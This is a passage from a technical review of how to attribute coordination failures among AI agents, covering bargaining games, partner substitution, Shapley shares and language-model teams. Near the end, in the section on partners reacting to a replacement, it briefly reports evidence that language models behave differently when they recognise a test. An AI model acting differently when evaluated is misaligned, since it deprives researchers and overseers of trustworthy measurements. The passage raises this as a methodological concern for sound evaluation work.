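Symmetry does little to help agents coordinate without such a device. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two simulated learners with no memory of earlier rounds each kept choosing their favourite option in the Battle of the Sexes, and both scored zero. Language models can also fail to coordinate when they play repeatedly, and *FAIRGAME* (2025) found large differences between models in how well they learned to match each other's choices. Symmetry may even make agreement harder. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargaining over road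 space for two kinds of traffic agreed in 6.67% of cases when the traffic densities were equal and in 35% when they were unequal.

### Training agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested their argument by training agents in four repeated games. Two of these, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players, each with its own colour, collect coins on a grid. A player earns 1 for any coin it collects but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best when each collects only its own colour.

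The other two games, the concert game and a Coin Game with two coins on the grid at a time, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In this Coin Game, the players can take the "Cooperation coin" only by reaching it together, and only the player of its colour can take the "Disagreement coin". Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but favours one player, so a rule that takes inequality into account would sometimes let the other player take a Disagreement coin.

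The researchers used two learning methods. The first, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, plus a punishment policy for when the partner seems to defect. They gave some of these agents the utilitarian function and others an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards. In the second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each learner accounts for how its own update will affect what the other learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function.

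They then compared pairs of agents that had trained together, a setting they call self-play, with pairs from separate training runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than pairs trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones.

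*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues), an earlier working draft from the same project, gives average payoffs for the concert game over 40 training runs.

| Pair | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
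| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tit-for-tat agents were close to the frontier with any partner that shared their norm, even one they had never played with, but got nothing with a partner that did not. A test on utilitarian agents alone would have found almost nothing wrong with any of them. The mixed pairs failed completely partly because the researchers discarded utilitarian runs that had learned the egalitarian outcome.

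Nobody assigned norms to the LOLA agents, which makes their result more informative. The same algorithm trained them all, and they differed only in their training run, yet the total payoff fell from 4.03 to 2.00 when the researchers paired agents from different runs. Some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating, so it is hard to call any one of these agents defective.

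In the asymmetric Coin Game, it also mattered which player held which norm. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions, utilitarian pairs scored 0.82 and inequity-averse pairs 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the norms assigned one way and 0.92 the other way. This is probably because a utilitarian agent in the favoured position treats taking Disagreement coins as defection and punishes its partner for it. When the inequity-averse agent is favoured, its utilitarian partner doesn't take those coins, so there is no reason to punish it.

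Different agents sometimes do better together than identical ones, since a difference between two agents only hurts the pair if it leads to choices that clash. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated with each other. When their goals conflicted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8% joint efficiency together, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% with copies of themselves. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as the goals became more compatible. Unlike the trained agents, these models could talk to each other.

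### Consistent agents that are incompatible

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent negotiators could fail to settle on the same efficient outcome, because the ability to do so is largely separate from bargaining skill. Loftin and colleagues give definitions that make this distinction precise.

An agent is called consistent if, whatever its partner does, its average payoff is very likely to be within a tolerance ε of what the best fixed action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.

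Two agents are compatible if, with high probability, some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium would give neither of them more than ε above their average payoff. "Pareto-optimal" here means that no other equilibrium is better for both players. This standard is weaker than the Pareto frontier because it compares equilibria only with each other. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents who always defect count as compatible even though they fall far short of the frontier.

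The Battle of the Sexes shows why consistent agents are not always compatible. Agents that are merely stubborn, however, do not meet the definition of consistency. If A always goes to the opera and B always goes to the football, each gets 0 and would have got 1 by going where the other went.

Suppose each agent goes to its own favourite two thirds of the time, at random. Against this partner, A earns an average of 2/3 whether it chooses opera (2 × 1/3) or football (1 × 2/3), and the same holds for B. Neither could earn more on average by choosing differently, so both pass the test of consistency against this partner. But they meet in only four rounds out of nine on average, and each earns less than the 1 it would get by always meeting at the other's favourite. Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that consistent learners can settle on inefficient outcomes of this kind in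 any two-player game that has them.

Compatible agents often rely on a convention. Loftin and colleagues describe a population whose members use their first few moves as a handshake to signal their private preferences, then play an agreed equilibrium. If the partner deviates, they switch to a safe learning rule. The paper proves that such agents are both consistent and compatible with each other. But a newcomer guessing a ten-move handshake with two possible actions per move has less than one chance in a thousand of getting it right.

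Can a newcomer learn to cooperate by studying records of the population? The paper measures success by the partner's payoff, compared with the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner. The answer depends on what the population is like:

- If its members are consistent but not compatible, even unlimited records may not be enough, since the members may never reach a good outcome for the newcomer to copy.
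- If they are compatible but not consistent, a partner may punish one mistake for the rest of the game. The newcomer must then copy the handshake perfectly, and the number of records it needs grows exponentially with the handshake's length. Ten moves with two actions each allow over a million different openings.
- If they are both, the newcomer can imitate a member just long enough to learn the partner's preferences. It then commits to a fixed mixture of actions, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner nearly as much as before. The records needed still grow exponentially, but with the length of the imitation phase rather than of the whole game.

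A newcomer that doesn't know this population's handshake, which is a local convention, would do badly with every member, while the members would do well with each other. Averaging over partners would then show a large individual effect for the newcomer, although it lacks only that convention. The members would also look incompetent if they were placed among agents that use a different handshake.

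### Perfect control and poor cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) considers people, called principals, who each delegate their decisions to a machine agent. It separates four things that can go wrong and measures each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Individual | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's |
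| Capability | How close an agent comes to the best payoff it could get, given what the others do | How far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the highest total |

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so two individually capable cars both take it and get 3 each. Their total is 6, whereas they would get 8 if they split up. Each car has an individual capability of 1, but the pair has a collective capability of 0.

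The principals' welfare regret is the gap between their best attainable average payoff and the one they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that it is at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers individual misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's alignment with its principal, m̂ᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure distances between preferences. Inside the square brackets, w* is the agents' best average payoff, w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest their average payoff can fall when they make individual errors. The bracket adds the cost of individual errors to the part of the gap between w₀ and w* that the agents' collective capability, CC, does not close. The factor r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.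 R corrects for differences between principals' conversion rates, and disappears if the rates are equal or the agents' preferences are identical.

Collective alignment mainly limits the gap between the best attainable average payoff and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once.

If every agent shares its principal's preferences and makes no individual errors, the first term and the loss from errors are both zero, but the loss from poor cooperation remains. It can be almost as large as the whole range of payoffs. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma on a scale from 0 to 1, where mutual cooperation gives an average payoff of 1 − x/2 and mutual defection gives x/2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the principals lose 1 − x, which is 0.98 if x is 0.02. Making the agents' preferences more alike may not prevent this loss. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players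 name prices and both receive roughly the lower one, with a small bonus for the player who named it. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest price allowed. As the number of possible prices grows, the players' preferences become almost identical, yet the loss approaches the whole range of payoffs.

However, a large loss doesn't prove that the agents cooperated badly. Sourbut and colleagues also construct a game whose equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which the players can lose nearly everything through small individual errors.

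They checked the bounds on randomly generated games, fixing three measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. They used 25 games for each value of the fourth measure, each with about ten outcomes. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games, and low collective alignment limited how high welfare could get. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser.

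The researchers also estimated the four measures from limited observations in 100 random games of each size, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Observing agents only when they act together does not reveal how well they would do alone, so the researchers had to assume they could observe both. Even then, the method gives collective capability as a single number for the whole group and does not divide it between the members.

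### Should one agent have given way?

One objection is that both agents in a mismatch are responsible for being inflexible, since each could have gained by accepting the efficient outcome its partner was offering. The definitions above support this. When A goes to the opera and B to the football, both fail the consistency test, and both have an individual capability of 0 because each got the worst payoff available against the other's choice.

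Experiments also support this. Stastny and colleagues built a flexible version of tit-for-tat that accepts several welfare functions and picks again at random when it detects that its partner is following a different one. In the asymmetric Coin Game, replacing either agent in the mixed pair with a flexible one recovered most of the loss. The pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the flexible agent replaced the utilitarian one, and to 0.69 when it replaced the inequity-averse one.

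The first part of the reply is that an agent's flexibility can reward its partner for being inflexible. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues let agents in the concert game announce which welfare functions they would accept, then chose one at random from those on both lists. When both agents were flexible, A got 3 and B got 1.5 on average. But if the other stayed flexible, A could get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and B could get 2 by accepting only the egalitarian one. If both did this, they got nothing. The draft compares this to Thomas Schelling's example of a house sale, in which a buyer whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 "wins", unless the seller is already committed to $19,000.

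If an agent is known to give way, its partners learn to insist. But if both agents give way, they fail to coordinate, just as they do when both insist. The Battle of the Sexes shows this if we relabel each player's choices as "insist" (choose the event it prefers) and "give way" (choose the event its partner prefers).

| | B insists (football) | B yields (opera) |
|---|---|---|
| A insists (opera) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
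| A yields (football) | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two agents that always yield get exactly as little as two that always insist. They face the original problem again, except that they now have to make different choices, with one yielding and the other insisting, rather than the same one. "Always yield" is therefore a better reply to a partner who insists, but not a better policy in general.

Repetition doesn't help if both agents follow the rule "go where your partner went last time", because after one miss they would swap places forever. If each switched with probability one half after a miss, they would meet within two more rounds on average. But a partner who never switched would always get its favourite, so this policy can be exploited too. Concessions can also waste value without a complete miss. In *Sharing the Road*, fairness-minded agents seemed to reach agreement more easily by conceding to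 each other, but they left some of the road space unallocated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that, to avoid rewarding stubbornness, an agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes. In the concert game, a utilitarian A considers payoffs of 4 for A and 1 for B fair, while an egalitarian B considers 2 each fair. A will then go below 4 only if B gets less than 1, and B will go below 2 only if A gets less than 2. They can agree on payoffs just under 2 for A and just under 1 for B, for example by meeting at each concert about a third of the time and missing each other the rest of the time.

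These payoffs are also close to the most that the two norms allow if each is an equilibrium. If A's utilitarian policy could earn more than 2 against B's egalitarian one, an egalitarian A would gain by switching to it, so the egalitarian pair would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, B can earn at most 1. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy can earn more than this when the norms differ only by becoming exploitable.

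An agent may be able to be somewhat flexible without ending up worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining strategies that leave all sides better off whatever their original strategies were, without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* shows that, under certain conditions, agents who each choose their best strategy will avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone than every efficient outcome. The conditions include that the agents know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. A complete miss in the concert game is one such outcome, because every efficient outcome gives A at least 2 and B at least 1.

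The case for calling the agents inflexible is therefore strongest for the loss between (0, 0) and roughly (2, 1), if they could have avoided it without inviting exploitation. To get from there to the frontier, at least one agent would have to accept more of the other's idea of fairness, and a formula can determine which one only if it is based on a welfare function of its own.

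## Experiments that replace one agent and rerun the interaction

Partner substitution means replacing one agent of a pair, keeping the other agent and the task fixed, and rerunning the interaction. When Stastny and colleagues replaced one member of a mismatched pair with a flexible agent, the pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 or 0.69, depending on which member they replaced. The method works without a payoff table or a model of the environment, but the experimenter has to choose the replacement's reference policy, and a different choice can reverse the result.

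People seem to make similar comparisons in their heads. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that whether one person helped or hindered another depends on at least the person's intention and the difference the action made. Partner substitution provides evidence only about the difference. In machine learning, the idea goes back to "difference rewards", which train each member of a team on the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that member had taken a default action.

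### How to run the experiment

Suppose A and B have fallen short of the best joint score. A full experiment has five steps.

1. Fix the task, including the instructions, the payoffs, the time limit and what each side knows.
2. Choose a reference policy R for each agent.
3. Run four pairings: the original pair, R with B, A with R, and R in both places.
4. Repeat each pairing often enough to average out chance.
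5. If the task has different roles, such as buyer and seller, swap them and repeat.

We can then compare the average joint scores. If J(R, B) is the average score with R in A's place, the Shapley share for A is

½[J(R, B) − J(A, B)] + ½[J(R, R) − J(A, R)],

and B's share has the same form. The two shares add up to J(R, R) − J(A, B). This equals the pair's shortfall only if the two reference policies reach the best joint score together.

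Scores vary by chance between runs, so detecting the effect of replacing an agent can take many runs. Suppose the joint score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and replacing A appears to raise the average by 1 point. With 32 runs of each pairing, this difference is twice its standard error. Estimating the interaction remainder with the same precision takes 64 runs of each pairing, because it combines four averages instead of two.

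Swapping roles matters because a pair may lose value in one role assignment and almost none in the other, as the mixed pairs did in the asymmetric Coin Game.

### Choosing the reference policy

In the Stag Hunt, suppose A hunts stag and B hunts hare, so their total payoff is 3 out of a possible 8. The table shows the total after each replacement and the resulting Shapley shares.

| Reference policy | A replaced | B replaced | Both replaced | A's share | B's share |
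|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available policy | 6 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Always hunt stag | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Always hunt hare | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

If the reference policy always hunts stag, replacing A changes nothing, and replacing B recovers all 5 points. If it always hunts hare, only replacing A recovers any points. Hunting hare is a defensible standard because it guarantees a payoff of 3 whatever the partner does. The shares in the last row add up to only 3 because two hare hunters would still be 2 points below the best total.

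All three rows are correct, but they answer different questions. The next table lists the main candidates for a reference policy.

| Reference policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The best policy for this partner | How much could anyone in this agent's position have recovered? |
| A fixed cooperative policy | How much did the pair lose because the agent departed from this standard? |
| A self-interested policy | Did the agent treat others better or worse than a self-interested agent would have? |
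| A different model | Would the pair do better with that model in this position? |
| Nothing (removal) | What does the agent's presence add? |

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the best policy for this partner in their formulas, and choosing that policy involves hindsight. To choose hare, A would have needed to know that B was going to hunt hare. Researchers can't calculate the best policy exactly for a long negotiation, so they have to approximate it by training an agent against that partner.

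A fixed cooperative policy is easier to specify, but the result depends on which policy is chosen. Suppose two agents defect in all 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and score 100 in total. Replacing one of them with an unconditional cooperator raises the total to 250. Replacing one with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, raises it only to 103. With either policy, replacing both agents gives 300, and the Shapley shares are 100 each. But the interaction remainder is −100 with unconditional cooperators and 194 with tit-for-tat. The choice of policy therefore determines whether the loss appears to be one that either agent could mostly have repaired alone or one that only a joint change could repair.

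Using a different model as the reference is often the most practical option. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran games between copies of the same Llama model, which already serve as reruns of the mixed Llama pair with one agent replaced. The results support replacing the small model in that version of the game, although a third model might have improved the outcome in either position.

Removing an agent makes little sense when the interaction needs both. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a deal worth 16 to them together, when the best deal was worth 20. Removing either one eliminates the deal and its whole value of 16. This shows that both were necessary, but not how much each contributed to the shortfall of 4.

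### Comparing an agent with a self-interested one

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by comparing an agent's behaviour with the outcome that a self-interested actor would have produced in similar circumstances. The comparison covers a chosen period and region of the environment and holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. Finding the self-interested policy is therefore a single-agent planning problem, which is much easier to solve than the full game.

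We can apply this standard to the small games by measuring an agent's effect by its partner's payoff. When A hunts stag and B hunts hare, a self-interested agent in A's place would have hunted hare and B would still have got 3, so A had the same effect on B as a self-interested agent. A self-interested agent in B's place would have hunted stag, giving A 4 instead of 0, so B left A 4 points worse off than a self-interested agent would have.

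In mutual defection, by contrast, both agents score zero, because a self-interested agent would also have defected. The scores therefore attribute none of the pair's 4-point loss to either agent. An agent that cooperates with a defector scores +4, because its partner gets 5 instead of 1. These scores seem right as a description of how the agents treated each other, but they cannot divide a loss that comes from ordinary self-interest.

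Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to a varied pool of behaviours in social dilemmas, where the agents' interests partly conflict, and in multi-step predator–prey games. They conclude that cooperation needs a clear definition, because judging it by intuition or a poorly chosen formula can be misleading. For attribution, the measure is most useful for identifying agents that made their partners worse off without benefiting themselves.

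### Comparing an agent with the best possible partner

Another method divides the pair's score by the score that the best possible partner would have reached with the same agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, use this ratio to test zero-shot coordination, the ability to work with partners that an agent has never met. They call it Best Response Proximity:

J(A, B) / J(best response to B, B).

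An agent that scores 18 with a partner who allows at most 20 gets a ratio of 0.9, while one that scores 100 with a partner who allows at most 200 gets 0.5. The ratio therefore keeps a weak partner from lowering a good agent's result. In practice, another trained agent is used as the best response, so the ratio is too high if that agent scores less than the partner allows.

The researchers produced the partners by training agents with extra rewards for particular events in the game, which gave them different habits. They chose partners whose best responses differed, and added less skilled versions from earlier in training. The final score is the average of the middle half of the ratios across many partners.

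In a football task with three attackers, agents trained only with copies of themselves scored 0.20, compared with 0.66 to 0.81 for six methods designed for new partners. In Overcooked, where players cook and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen, agents generally scored lower with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. This difference might not have appeared in raw scores, because expert partners make higher scores possible.

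Wang and colleagues also compared their results with tests on human partners. Across five training methods, the rank correlation with the human results was 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in another. With ordinary self-play agents as partners, it was 0.70 and 0.10. This is encouraging, but with five methods, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1. The comparison also tests the choice of partners and the ratio together, and the choice of partners may account for most of the agreement.

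The ratio measures only how well an agent adapts to its partner. Two hare hunters each score 6/6 = 1, even though they are 2 points short of the best total, because no partner could reach a higher total with a hare hunter. Adding a constant to every payoff can also change the ratio, but does not change the differences between joint scores. For example, a stag hunter with a hare hunter scores 3/6 = 0.5, but if we add 10 to every payoff, the ratio becomes 23/26, or about 0.88.

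A high score also does not show that two agents worked together. If one cook could prepare every dish alone, a partner that kept out of the way might score well. Bhambri et al. (2025) criticise evaluating human–AI teams only by their reward for completing the task, and propose measuring how much the agents rely on each other's actions to reach the goal.

### Replacing members of language-model teams

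Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, tested how the results change when researchers replace agents in different ways. They treat attribution as a game with three settings:

- the intervention, which is what happens to an agent's place in the system
- the coalition weights, which determine how much each combination of other replaced agents counts
- the metric, such as task success or the amount of text the models process

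If S is a group of agents already replaced and ν(S) is the system's average score in that state, agent i's attribution is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) [ν(S and i replaced) − ν(S)],

where the sum covers every group that does not include i. A positive value means that the intervention improves the system. For a pair, S is either empty or contains only the partner. Giving each case a weight of one half produces the Shapley value. Putting all the weight on the empty group produces the leave-one-out score, the effect of replacing one agent while everyone else stays the same.

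The main experiments used teams of four or five specialised GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a simplified Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The researchers connected the agents in four ways. Independent agents did not communicate, while decentralised agents shared their findings with one another. In centralised teams, an additional agent called the orchestrator assigned the work and wrote the final answer. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and direct links between workers. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the attributions on 100 tasks and tested them on 200 others, running each configuration three times.

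Removing an agent lowered the success rate in 91% of cases, whereas replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B raised it in 46% and improving its prompt raised it in 61%. Removing the orchestrator did the most damage in every team that had one, with effects between −0.16 and −0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the orchestrator's model generally made little difference, between −0.04 and +0.03. Among the workers, removing the agent that wrote the code on LiveCodeBench did the most damage, with effects of −0.62 and −0.64 in teams without an orchestrator, but improving its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

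An indispensable agent may have little room for improvement. An earlier method used removal to decide which agents' prompts to improve. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent chosen this way, average success was 44.2%. Choosing the agent by the leave-one-out effect of the prompt change gave 48.0%, and choosing it by the Shapley value of that change gave 49.1%. An attribution experiment meant to decide what to repair should therefore use a repair that somebody might actually make.

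The researchers tried five smaller models as replacements in PlanCraft teams that originally used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The agents' rankings changed with the replacement model, particularly near the bottom. Larger replacements were not consistently better. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was close to removing the agent.

Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of agents. In MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team, Lu and colleagues replaced the agents' models one at a time with Qwen 3.5 and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The two metrics ranked the agents in almost opposite orders. Replacing the specialists' model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both. This resembles the problem of choosing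 a joint score for two negotiators, although the two aims here belong to one team rather than to separate agents.

### Leave-one-out or the Shapley value?

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of agents. A team of six has 63 combinations with at least one agent, while leave-one-out requires only seven tests. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

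The leave-one-out and Shapley methods usually ranked agents similarly. Their average rank correlation was 0.82 for removal and about 0.65 for model replacement. The researchers also intervened on agents in ranked order and averaged the success rates along the way. This average was typically 0.38, and it was only 0.004 lower with the leave-one-out ranking than with the Shapley ranking.

Redundant agents caused the clearest disagreement between leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Two WorkBench agents both handled customer records and email, so removing either one made little difference while the other remained. Leave-one-out gave most agents on this benchmark near-zero scores, whereas the Shapley value also counted what they added to smaller teams. The correlation for leave-one-out fell to 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralised ones.

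For a pair, leave-one-out and the Shapley value always rank the agents in the same order, because the Shapley value adds half of the interaction remainder to each agent's individual effect. Leave-one-out also saves much less work than it does for larger groups, since it needs three of the four pairings. Without the fourth, the remainder can't be calculated, and it is the only sign that the two agents could do better by changing together.

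All of these systems were teams with a common task, so applying the findings to agents with different interests is an inference. Results should still depend on the intervention and the metric, because this dependence follows from the definitions and already appears in the Stag Hunt. It is less clear whether a given kind of replacement would have similar effects. A better team member raises the team's shared score, but a more cooperative negotiator may raise the total while getting less itself, and the other side may respond by demanding more.

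### Can a language model imagine the rerun?

Reruns are expensive. On BrowseComp-Plus, removing agents to test every combination cost about $4,165 for one run across all four communication structures, while asking a language model to estimate the same results cost at most $23.

Lu and colleagues compared a judge's estimates with the results of removing the agents. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, the strongest judge on PlanCraft. The first number in each cell is R², which is 1 if the estimates match the actual scores exactly, 0 if they are no closer than guessing the average every time, and negative if they are worse. The second number is the rank correlation, which measures only how well the judge ranked the combinations.

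| Team structure | PlanCraft | WorkBench | BrowseComp-Plus | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 / 0.47 | −2.54 / 0.93 | −2169 / −0.74 | 0.96 / 0.76 |
| Decentralised | 0.78 / 0.72 | −1.10 / 0.84 | 0.22 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.77 |
| Centralised | −15.61 / 0.74 | −0.38 / 0.81 | −1.20 / 0.36 | −0.79 / 0.84 |
| Hybrid | −2.16 / −0.08 | −0.32 / 0.61 | −1.04 / −0.27 | −0.26 / 0.80 |

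The judge often got the order roughly right but the size of the effects badly wrong. Its main error was overestimating how well a team would do without some of its members. On individual PlanCraft tasks, judges' predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed.

The estimates were best for independent teams on LiveCodeBench, where only one agent can write code and any team without it must fail. They were worst for independent teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The full team solved only 4% of those tasks and reduced teams also did badly, but the judges predicted success rates of 20% to 50%. R² was very negative partly because the actual scores varied so little.

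A stronger model did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 was less accurate than GPT-5-mini on PlanCraft, with an R² of −39.48 for centralised teams. Giving the judge a detailed rubric, asking it to revise its answer, or taking a majority vote of three answers did not consistently help either. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, these variants overestimated the average score by 0.43 to 0.47, when the true averages were 0.11 to 0.15. Actual removals are noisy too, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 when repeated, but that is not enough noise to explain estimates several times too high.

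This evidence is about imagining a team with an agent removed. A judge might be better at imagining a different offer in a two-party negotiation, but its estimates are weak evidence for how many points an agent lost until somebody checks them against actual reruns.

### Replaying a single episode

To find out what would have happened in one particular interaction, which average scores can't show, we need to change a single action and keep the circumstances, including luck, the same. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) do this with a causal model in *Agent-Specific Effects*. They work out which hidden chance events are consistent with the record, sample from them, and recalculate the later events with a different action. The average change in the outcome is the action's total counterfactual effect.

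Their main example is again a simulated AI that recommends treatments for sepsis to a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have lived if it had recommended E. Treatment E may be better, or recommending it might have led the clinician to override the AI and choose another treatment. The total effect doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

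To separate them, the researchers compare three scenarios:

- **Actual:** the AI recommends C, and both agents act as they did.
- **Changed:** the AI recommends E, and both agents respond naturally from then on.
- **Mixed:** the AI acts as it did in the actual scenario, while the clinician acts as in the changed one.

The clinician-specific effect is the part of the AI's influence that passes through the clinician. It equals the difference in outcome between the mixed and actual scenarios, and it is zero if the clinician never overrides the AI.

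The researchers simulated failed treatments and looked for single actions that would have given at least an 80% chance of success. They found 9,197 such actions across different levels of trust between the clinician and the AI. Even at a fairly high level of trust, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's changed behaviour would have rescued most of the failed treatments even if the AI's actions had stayed the same.

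Dividing an effect between the agents and the environment is also difficult because the change when only the agents respond and the change when only the patient's condition responds need not add up to the total, as Triantafyllou and colleagues show in later work on decomposing such effects. For example, an agent's new action may help only if the patient's condition has changed as well. The researchers therefore measure the patient's part by starting from the fully changed scenario and calculating how much would be lost if the original action had determined the patient's condition while the agents kept their new responses. Measured this way, the two parts always add up to the total effect.

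These calculations assume that the possible outcomes of each event can be ranked so that a higher value of the hidden chance variable never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. In a test with a known causal model, small errors in the agents' estimated policies did little harm, but choosing the wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate. The severity of an illness may have a natural ranking, but it is unclear how to rank the possible replies in a negotiation. For language models, a simpler option is to replace a message and rerun the interaction from that point many times. This estimates how well the new message works on average from there, rather than what would have happened with the original luck.

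### When the partner reacts to the replacement

One objection to partner substitution is that a new agent changes how its partner behaves. If the score rises after we replace A, perhaps B deserves the credit for acting differently.

Partner substitution keeps B's policy fixed, but B's actions can still change in response to its new partner. Often, we want to measure this reaction. Suppose A opens with a threat and B responds by hiding its priorities, while a politer replacement gets B to reveal them, which leads to a better deal. The improvement is a real effect of replacing A's policy in that pair. Influencing the other side is most of what a negotiator does, so excluding B's reaction would exclude most of A's effect.

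B's reaction is a problem if we want to know whether A's proposals were good in themselves. As in the sepsis example, a different proposal may work only because it prompts the partner to act differently. Holding B's original actions fixed would remove its reaction, but in a conversation B's replies might then answer messages that nobody sent in the rerun.

Another problem is that B may react to the experiment rather than to the new policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites evidence that language models can behave differently when they recognise a test. It describes this as a particular risk in simulations that differ greatly from the settings where people currently use such agents. If B remembers earlier runs, it may also learn from them and change its policy. Researchers can limit this by resetting B's memory. They can also rerun the interaction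 with the original A, using the replacement's name and introduction. If the score still changes, B is reacting to something other than A's policy.

Replacing one agent can also mislead when the replacement follows a different convention. Suppose two agents score 10 together when they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. A and B always choose left, while the reference policy always chooses right. Replacing either agent lowers the score from 10 to 0, but replacing both brings it back to 10. The individual effects are −10 each, the interaction remainder is 20, and both Shapley shares are zero. Without the fourth pairing, in which both agents are replaced, we could mistake A and B's shared convention for individual skill.

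## Round-robin studies of human negotiators and teams

Researchers can reset a language model's memory and run the same interaction again, but they can't do this with people. Psychologists often use a round robin instead, then use a statistical model to separate individual effects from pair-specific ones.

### The Social Relations Model

The Social Relations Model is the usual model for round-robin data. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020) write one person's liking for another as the sum of the group's average liking, an effect for each of the two people, and an effect for the pair.

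The same model works for payoffs. If x_ij is what negotiator i earns from a deal with negotiator j, then

x_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij.

Here μ is the average payoff. The actor effect, α_i, is how much more than average i earns across partners. The partner effect, β_j, is how much more than average people earn when they face j. The relationship effect, γ_ij, is the rest of i's payoff with j. Suppose the average payoff is 7, A's actor effect is 1, and B's partner effect is −2. Without a relationship effect, A would earn 7 + 1 − 2 = 6 from a deal with B. If A actually earns 8, the relationship effect is 2.

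### From separate payoffs to a joint score

Attributing a pair's shortfall requires a model of the joint score, which is the same for both members. If the joint score is the sum of the payoffs, adding x_ij and x_ji gives

y_ij = m + a_i + a_j + r_ij,

where m = 2μ, a_i = α_i + β_i and r_ij = γ_ij + γ_ji. A person's individual effect on the joint score is therefore the person's actor effect plus the person's partner effect. Researchers can use this equation for language models too. Four imaginary negotiators show what it measures.

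| Negotiator's habit | Actor effect | Partner effect | Effect on the joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes value from partners | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gives value to partners | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Finds trades that help both sides | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Makes threats that cost partners and gain nothing | 0 | −2 | −2 |

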